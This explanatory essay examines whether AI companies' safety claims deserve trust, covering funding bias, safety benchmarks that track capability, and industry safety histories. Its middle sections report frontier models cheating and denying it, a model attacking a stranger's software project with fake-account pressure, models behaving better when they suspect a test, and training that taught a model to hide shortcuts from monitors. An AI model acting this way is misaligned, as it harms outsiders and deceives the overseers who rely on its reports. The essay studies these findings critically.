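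The discount for sponsorship depends on whether sponsorship raises the rate of favourable results by a larger factor for drugs that don't work than for drugs that do. Cochrane's averages don't separate the two, so 1.27 can't be used as the discount. Suppose an independent trial favours a drug 60% of the time if it works and 30% if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. If sponsorship multiplied both figures by 1.27, they would become about 76% and 38%, and the ratio would still be 2. A favourable result would be just as informative as before, and an unfavourable one would count more heavily against the drug.

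Companies may also sponsor more trials of promising drugs, which would produce favourable results even without bias. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues are trying to reduce this problem by comparing similar trials that other researchers had already grouped together. Their database covers 4,936 trials, and in a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them, commercial funding exaggerated a treatment's effect by a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). If other trials found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, commercially funded ones would typically find a cut of 28%. A difference of that size matters, but it would seldom make a useless drug look impressive.

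Some studies find no significant effect of funding, including *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of additives to infant formula. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials (80%) had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 (64%) with declared funding from elsewhere. The ratio is about 1.26, which is close to Cochrane's. With only 11 trials in the comparison group, the review could easily have missed an effect of the usual size. Roig-Loscertales is right that nobody should assume a particular sponsored study is wrong, but giving up the notion of funding bias would discard useful information about sponsored studies on average.

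### Who pays for research on AI

No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded AI papers are growing in number and influence. These papers are also more insular in what they cite and favour recent work. This shows that companies influence which research gets attention, but it doesn't show whether the findings favour them. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research into language technology, takes its evidence of harm from medicine and nutrition. It cites an analysis in which nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions as studies with no industry money.

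AI companies can influence research by controlling access, a power that drug companies mostly lack. An independent laboratory can buy a drug and test it, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data that scientists need to study their products. A researcher with no company funding may therefore still depend on a company for access. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, the company could redact evidence and end part of the study.

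Disclosure at least tells readers when to discount a claim. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a 2024 article that called for science-based AI policy, and found that five of its seventeen authors had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. *Pitfalls* also compares the technology industry's influence on research to that of tobacco companies. The comparison is a fair warning about methods, but it can't show that AI companies are wrong about their products, because it was other evidence that showed tobacco companies were wrong about theirs.

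*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of AI coding tools, is more open about the problem. It calls the studies of GitHub's Copilot rigorous, notes that GitHub paid for them, and tells readers to weight such findings "accordingly". Going by the medical evidence, a controlled experiment with a published method probably deserves a modest discount, like a drug trial. A company's general assessment of whether its model is safe leaves far more room for choosing evidence, as did the passive-smoking reviews, very few of which were systematic. Such an assessment may deserve almost no weight unless the company also provides evidence that outsiders can check.

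### Knowledge or bias

The people with the most to gain from a claim often know the most about it. If opera enthusiasts are unusually likely to think that opera is best for human welfare, they may be biased, or they may have learned something about opera that others haven't. Anthropic's staff could say the same about their belief that a careful company makes the AI race safer. Lewis raises this problem in a footnote and suggests some ways to tell the two explanations apart, though none is decisive.

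One way to tell whether insiders know something that others don't is to check their record on related questions. If they often hold views that everyone else later adopts, they probably do. But the questions have to be closely related. An engineer who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve has shown good judgement about AI progress, but not about whether their employer should be speeding it up.

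Lewis also suggests watching which way well-informed people move. If the best thinkers tend to leave the opera for malaria charities, that counts against the opera. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI and Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic are similar evidence, but people also join these companies because they think a careful AI developer is useful. Someone who loses faith in a company's strategy may also resign and stop counting as an insider, so the remaining staff will look more united than everyone who has seen the evidence.

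The order in which people met the ideas can also help reveal bias. If people who loved opera before they thought about welfare are much more likely to combine the two than people who thought about welfare first, at least one group is biased. Amodei feared superintelligence before he had a company, so the company can't have caused the fear, though it could still have affected his view of what to do about it. Comparing employees by when they formed their views would be harder, because people choose employers they already agree with.

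Giving insiders' knowledge to people without insiders' interests would be more informative. METR's study of Anthropic came fairly close to this, although the company controlled METR's access. METR's staff backed some of the company's claims and questioned others.

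## Whether safety scores rise with capability

OpenAI's 2023 claim that safety and capability are correlated is partly a claim about test scores. Anyone who can test enough models can check it, whatever the companies would prefer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad attempt in *Safetywashing*. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group.

One worry is safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A company can do this without meaning to. If a safety test mostly measures general ability, a larger model will score better on it, and the company can report progress on safety without having done any safety work.

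### How the study worked

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks (standard tests of subjects such as school maths, medicine and common sense). Some tests are harder than others, so they standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 1 on any test then meant one standard deviation above the models' average on that test.

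Next they used principal component analysis to reduce the 12 columns to a single number for each model. This method finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Models that are good at maths are usually good at medicine too, so this sum (the first principal component) increases with both and works as a general capability score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and 78.3% among 27 base models, which only continue a text.

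Finally, they ranked the chat models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

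Two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability as strongly as that looks much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
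| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people of different ages, races and genders alike | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that defeats safeguards | −0.28 |
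| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The paper gives these figures as percentages, such as 78.7% for MT-Bench. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. They also rose with the computing power used in training, so a developer could improve them just by using more of it. ETHICS was one of these benchmarks, and Dan Hendrycks, the study's senior author, had led the work on it, so reporting that result went against his own interest.

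Even with the correlation for MT-Bench, the most capable of the 26 models would probably not be the one whose answers people liked most. By the arithmetic in section 1, a correlation of about 0.85 gives an even chance that the same option ranks first on both measures when there are 20 options, and the chance is lower with 26.

The benchmarks at the top of the table mostly test what a model knows or can work out, including what people consider right, while MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurements, because plausible arguments had often failed to predict which benchmark scores would rise with capability.

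### What a correlation can't settle

A high correlation between safety scores and capability has two possible explanations. One is that capability improves the kind of safety being measured. For example, an AI agent that misreads an instruction may delete the wrong files, and an agent that understands instructions better will do so less often. The other is that the benchmark is called a safety benchmark but measures capability.

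Some measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can improve simply because the model makes fewer mistakes. A common one, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it scores 0.10 because it is wrong less often. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. When they measured calibration error alone, the correlation was only 0.20.

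Researchers have since used some of the 2024 study's "safety" benchmarks to measure capability instead. *PropensityBench* (2025), a study of how readily AI agents do dangerous things, measures general capability with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which was one of the 2024 study's two measures of alignment. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, uses GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on the 2024 list, as one of its capability measures.

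But a benchmark that correlates highly with capability may be measuring both capability and safety, so Ren and colleagues go too far when they say it is probably measuring capability rather than safety. Comparing many models can't settle this, because training can also raise preference scores without a larger model, as it did for InstructGPT. To separate the effects of training and model size, a researcher has to change one while holding the other fixed, as OpenAI did when it compared models of the same size.

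If a benchmark measures something that safety requires, a high correlation with capability is good news, because the problem will shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues accept this and advise safety researchers to work on problems that better models won't solve. A company can then fairly say that its new model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but it shouldn't cite that as evidence that its safety research is keeping up.

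A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the study's data for nine benchmarks whose scores didn't rise with capability. Three of them, all tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), agreed closely with one another, but many of the others hardly agreed at all. A larger comparison of 56 benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), found that tests of the same capability ranked models consistently, while tests that shared a safety label such as "refusal" or "bias" often did not. The tests may still be well made, since one label can cover several different things, but "safety" in these studies isn't a single quantity that could rise or fall with capability.

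The choice of metric also matters. R-Judge, one benchmark in the agent-safety audit, tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. The common F1 score combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often the records it flags are actually unsafe, but gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record as safe. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, better than five of the 21 real models. F1 scores correlated strongly with general knowledge, at 0.72 to 0.82 depending on which developer was left out of the analysis. The correlation was only 0.04 to 0.32 when the measure was how often a model correctly cleared safe records. A company could therefore use the same answers to report that safety rises with capability or that it hardly does.

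Negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP tests knowledge and treats correct answers as less safe, so a model that knows more biology gets a lower safety score by design. The result shows that stronger models could help malicious users do more damage, but it doesn't measure how willing they are to do so.

### What newer models show

The models in *Safetywashing* were weak by today's standards. The examples in the paper range from a chat model with half a billion parameters to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which were good open models in early 2024. Such a wide range tends to produce stronger correlations than a group of similar models, so the paper's correlations don't show how today's leading models compare with one another.

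Honesty is a good area to check for change because many companies had measured it with TruthfulQA. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Hendrycks and others, separates honesty from accuracy. It treats a model's answer to a neutrally posed factual question as the model's belief. It then pressures the model to say something else, for example by casting it as a publicist for a client with something to hide. The model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and honest if what it says under pressure matches its belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

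In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most wouldn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Because there were no weaker models for comparison, this can't show whether cheating increases or decreases with capability, only that frontier capability hasn't eliminated it.

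*PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and avoiding dangerous actions. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), safety scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is in Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 for V3.2, a related model that doesn't. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the wide range of scores suggests that a developer's training methods affect this kind of safety more than a model's capability does.

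Many of these comparisons include too few models for any single figure to be reliable. In the agent-safety audit, seven models seemed to show a trade-off between clearing safe records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Another correlation, between a safety score and general knowledge, fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. A striking correlation from a handful of models is therefore unreliable, whether critics quote a negative one or companies quote a positive one.

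### Fewer attacks, or better guesses

The best recent evidence on behaviour comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find hidden data in a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

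*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. Long tasks produce more text than a model can hold at once, so the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before the attack and edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was outside its task. But even with as many as 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

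So Mythos 5 could usually give the right answer about the attack and still carry it out. A test like ETHICS would score only the answer. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 gave more bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated than less capable Anthropic models did, and every bad reason they recorded supported continuing the task. They call this a form of motivated reasoning.

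They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. OpenAI's models tried this more often as they got more capable, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. This is one likely reason for the increase, because a model stopped only by a lack of skill will attack more often as its skill grows. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

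Anthropic's later models reversed the trend. Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. This could be a success for safety training, which would show that a company can make capable models much safer within months. But the later models also suspected they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the fall came from better alignment and how much from models recognising the test.

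Anthropic examined similar incidents in its own testing and offers a more favourable explanation. It found that biased reasoning of this kind had declined across its models, and thinks changes in training may be responsible. That is plausible, but Anthropic also acknowledges that it is hard to build tests that predict what a model will do in real use.

One way to separate the two explanations is to change what a model believes about being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that did this with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Its pseudonymous author calls the experiment very tentative. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

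These results suggest that low scores for Fable 5.2 may be weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. It still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grading system. But the results also give some support to Anthropic's explanation for its earlier models. If Fable 5.2 is the first model to cheat much less when told about a test, as peralice believes, awareness of being tested may not account for all of the earlier fall in attacks. However, cheating on a benchmark is different from attacking a stranger, and in AISI's replays, models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack.

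*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic, using tools that read a model's internal states, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed. If the model behaved better because it detected a test, the published safety scores overstate its safety, and readers need to know by how much.

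### When training changes the evidence

Much of AISI's evidence came from reading the models' written reasoning, which developers also use to catch bad behaviour. Training the reasoning to look good makes it less useful for this purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

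Suppose for illustration that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned about 89 of them, then took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a 10% improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would see a much bigger one. But the total number of shortcuts would have risen by about a quarter, and the number of hidden ones would have roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept discussing its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the increase in hidden shortcuts.

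The run was not part of any model that Google released. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses it to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google had nothing obvious to gain by publishing the result, which makes it more credible. The result is also a reason to ask, whenever a safety score improves, whether the developer trained the model on what the score measures.

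### Failure rate and total risk

Even a perfectly accurate safety score would not show whether AI is becoming safer overall. In the system card (safety report) for Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned so far on almost every available measure, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs.

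Both statements can be true because total harm depends on three things:

total harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose a model carries out 10 million tasks a year and does harm in one out of every 10,000. If each of those 1,000 failures costs $1,000 on average, the total is $1 million. The model's successor fails half as often, in one task out of 20,000. Because it is more useful, customers give it 50 million tasks a year, so it fails 2,500 times. They also trust it with larger jobs and more access to their systems, and the average failure now costs $4,000. The total rises tenfold, to $10 million, although the failure rate has halved.

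To keep the total at $1 million, the company would have had to cut the failure rate to one in 200,000, a twentieth of the old rate. As a model becomes more useful, its failure rate has to fall further just to stop the total from rising. Ren and colleagues made a similar point in 2024, warning that a general improvement in models' properties doesn't mean overall risk decreases.

Tests also measure low failure rates poorly. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials, so a model that passes them all could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%. In 50 million similar tasks, that rate would mean 500,000 failures. The real number would probably be far lower, because ordinary tasks are much less likely to provoke a failure than trials designed to do so, but the trials alone couldn't establish that.

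A company could fairly answer that benefits grow too. In the example, harm per task rises only from 10 cents to 20 cents, and customers may gain far more than that from a better model. People doing the same work would also make mistakes. This is a good answer for ordinary errors that harm the customer, where a rise in total harm may be well worth accepting, but a poor one when the errors harm strangers, such as the maintainer in AISI's test, or when a single failure could do more harm than any number of useful tasks could make up for.

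## When profit made products safer in other industries

LeCun's comparison of AI to jet engines appeals to history. Flying became much safer while private companies built the engines and sold the tickets, so perhaps AI companies will make their products safer for the same reason. A critic can appeal to history too, by citing leaded petrol. The five cases below turned out differently, which helps show when profit and safety go together. But five chosen cases can only illustrate a pattern, not show how often it occurs.

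### Airlines and the 737 MAX

Before 1978 the US government controlled airlines' fares and routes. Economists who wanted to end these controls expected tickets to get cheaper, and many thought flying would stay safe because an airline known for crashes would lose passengers. Airlines that hoped to expand also stood to gain. Rose recounts that critics worried the good safety record of American jets had depended on the controls.

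Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined the records of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. The study compared each airline's accidents with its profits the year before, allowing for the length of its flights and general progress in aviation. An airline with an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher could expect about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 15% reduction to none. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the idea that profits and safety are linked simply because good managers both make money and prevent accidents.

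However, the finding that more profitable airlines were safer doesn't show that safety increased their profits. An airline that is losing money may put off maintenance or spend less on training. Competition that lowers profits could therefore make flying more dangerous, at least on smaller airlines, where the link was strongest. Rose found no clear link for the largest airlines. The data showed no rise in accident risk after 1978, but that can't all be credited to competition, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was enforcing minimum safety standards throughout.

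In a later study, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU reported that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, so safety did not simply rise with profit. A 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One possible reason is that managers close to a target are the most tempted to cut safety spending slightly to reach it.

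Other economists looked for evidence that investors punish companies for crashes. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that a fatal crash that raised doubts about a plane's structure cost the manufacturer's shareholders $21.3 million on average, and that regulation and lawsuits did not explain all of the loss. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that an airline's shares fell after crashes that were its own fault but not after other crashes, which is what we would expect if customers and insurers care about the cause. *Market forces and airline safety* (Scheraga and Ornstein) also found large movements in share prices, but attributed them to short-term trading and concluded that these movements gave airlines no direct reason to become safer.

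The share price also falls after the crash, and passengers have little information about how safe an airline is before one. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it may be the most important thing they sell.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how competition can work against safety. Boeing built the plane to compete with a new Airbus model, and sold it partly on the promise that pilots of the older 737 would not need expensive simulator training to fly it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly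 $400 million.

The MAX had larger engines that affected its stability, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to closer scrutiny and more training. In 2016 the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, without knowing that Boeing had just made it more powerful. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

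Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and presentations, which are hard to dismiss as partisan.

The crashes and the grounding of the MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, so saving $400 million was a bad bet even for shareholders if it raised the chance of such a disaster by more than two percentage points. Nobody at Boeing seems to have made that calculation, and some of the people in charge didn't know enough about the risk for the possible loss to influence them. The chief project engineer, who approved the stronger version of MCAS, told the committee he hadn't known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how slowly the test pilot had responded.

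The FAA was supposed to catch what Boeing missed, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. At least four of the employees who did checks for the FAA knew about the test pilot's ten seconds, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

### Nuclear power

Starting in the late 1990s, independent companies that sold electricity at market prices took over almost half of America's 103 nuclear reactors from traditional utilities. The new owners expected to profit from running the reactors better. According to Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), some policymakers feared that they would ignore safety, while others claimed that better management would improve it. Neither side had much direct evidence, because American reactors had always belonged to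 utilities whose prices the government regulated.

The optimists' argument depends on what a shutdown costs. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, since its fuel costs little and its staff are paid whether or not it is operating. Suppose a 2,000-megawatt plant sells its electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. It takes in $120,000 an hour, most of it profit once the plant is built, so a fault that closes it for two weeks costs about $40 million in lost sales, before any repairs. Under the old system, a utility could usually pass its costs on to customers, so it had less reason to avoid shutdowns.

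Hausman compared the plants that changed owners with those that didn't, before and after the sales. This method (difference-in-differences) removes the effects of industry-wide changes, such as a new safety rule for every reactor. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that signalled a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The plants also ran more of the time. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram) linked the sales and the mergers that followed to a 10% increase in operating efficiency.

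The improvement in safety is less certain than the increase in output. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, found that the rise in output held up with additional years of data. The safest conclusion is that the sold plants produced more electricity without becoming more dangerous by these measures, which is evidence against the prediction that profit-seeking owners would neglect safety.

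Hausman's explanation relies on both profit and a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without that regulator, an owner could keep earning money from a plant with a known fault. The cost of a shutdown gives owners a reason to prevent faults, but also a reason to put off looking for them. In late 2001, American regulators wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had not yet changed hands, to close by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner persuaded them to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant stayed shut for two years.

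None of these studies measured the risk people fear most, that of a catastrophe. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small faults are also less likely to have a disaster, which is reasonable but unproven. Owners also have different incentives to prevent disasters than to prevent small faults, because American law limits what they must pay after a major accident. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about ¥21.5 trillion, or nearly $200 billion. Few owners could pay that much, so they would be judgment-proof after a disaster of that size.

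### Cars

Carmakers long believed that safety was unprofitable. In 1956 Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards, and Chevrolet outsold it. Executives concluded that "safety doesn't sell", a saying often attributed to Lee Iacocca, who later ran Ford and then Chrysler. The belief was convenient for companies that preferred to spend money on styling and did not want customers to think about crashes. The evidence for it was weak, since Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before, and many of Ford's customers had paid extra for the safety equipment.

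In 1966, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had accused carmakers of neglecting safety, Congress ordered the government to set safety standards for new cars instead of relying on customer demand. That year about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By 2023 the figure was below 1.3. Better roads, action against drunk driving and improved medical care also contributed, so the standards and the carmakers account for only part of the improvement.

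Carmakers resisted some of the most useful changes. In April 1971 Iacocca and Henry Ford II went to the White House to complain about safety rules, including one that would have led to airbags, and the government delayed that rule. Ten years later the Reagan administration cancelled a later version. State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the decision and won in the Supreme Court in 1983. The court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". State Farm was also protecting its profits, but insurers pay when their customers get hurt, so its interest was much closer to the public's.

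By 1990 Chrysler, with Iacocca in charge, was fitting driver's airbags as standard in the cars it built in the United States and using them as a selling point in its advertising. A new federal rule required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, and Chrysler chose airbags, which earlier executives had called unsaleable.

Published crash tests gave buyers a way to compare cars on safety. The US government began releasing results in 1979, and in 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began rating cars in a more realistic frontal crash. Carmakers changed their designs to earn good ratings, and within about a decade most new models had them. The institute found that in real frontal crashes, drivers of cars with its top rating were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars with its lowest, though some of that gap may reflect differences in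 who buys which car.

The institute's next frontal test is the closest thing in these five cases to an experiment with market pressure. In 2012 it began crashing cars so that only the driver's-side quarter of the front hit a barrier. No law required a car to pass, and only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models did well. Manufacturers soon strengthened their cars, so publicity could clearly improve safety without a new rule. However, some companies had strengthened only the side that the institute tested. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did equally well.

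The pressure was also weaker when the victims weren't customers. American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022. Larger vehicles are only one suspected cause, but the institute found that vehicles with high fronts were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than vehicles with low, sloping fronts. Even so, a buyer who wants to protect their family may well choose the taller vehicle. European ratings have covered pedestrians since 1997, but American star ratings covered only the people inside the car throughout this rise in deaths.

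### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Alcohol worked too, but nobody could patent it. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive and claimed it was good for motorists and harmless to the public.

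Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the public would be poisoned so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before people noticed. In 1925 the head of the US Public Health Service called a conference and appointed a committee of experts. The committee spent about seven months examining 252 men who worked as drivers or in garages, and found no good reason for a ban. But it warned that harm might appear later and recommended that the government keep studying the question.

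Instead, the industry paid for most of the research over the next 40 years. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, was Ethyl's medical adviser and ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. At the 1925 conference, Kehoe had said that the companies would stop selling the additive if anyone could show that it was a real danger to the public. This left the public exposed until someone proved harm. Almost everyone with the money to look for proof was selling lead, so the lack of proof was weak evidence that the product was safe.

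Kehoe was probably sincere, and made a mistake that suited his sponsors. He found lead in the bodies of people in a Mexican village with hardly any cars and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. He could have measured the natural level only in people with no lead in their surroundings, and by then such people were very hard to find.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had no stake in the product. While measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from outside kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount in their bodies. He then examined layers of ice in Greenland, which hold a yearly record of the air, and found that lead had increased enormously since ancient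 times, most sharply after about 1940. The old ice, unlike the villagers, showed how much lead there was before people polluted the environment.

Profit eventually helped to remove lead from petrol, but only after a law had changed what was profitable. Carmakers planned to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970 by using catalytic converters, but lead ruins them. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted oil companies to supply unleaded petrol. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered oil companies to reduce the lead in the rest of their petrol. Ethyl fought the order in court and lost.

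Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by about half, and the average level in people's blood fell by 37%. From the late 1970s to around 1990, the average blood level dropped from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, though the removal of lead from food cans also helped. Health officials now investigate a child with a level of 3.5, well below the American average in the late 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the deaths in New Jersey.

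### Banks

Alan Greenspan, who ran the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, from 1987 to 2006, believed that self-interest would make banks careful. A bank that lends recklessly can lose its owners' money, and the banks that deal with it have reason to watch it. In testimony quoted in Reuters' *Former Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan says he's "shocked"* (2008), he called this mutual watching "a central pillar" of stable financial markets. Banks gained from the light supervision that followed. Greenspan had no bank of his own to profit from it, but he had defended free markets all his life.

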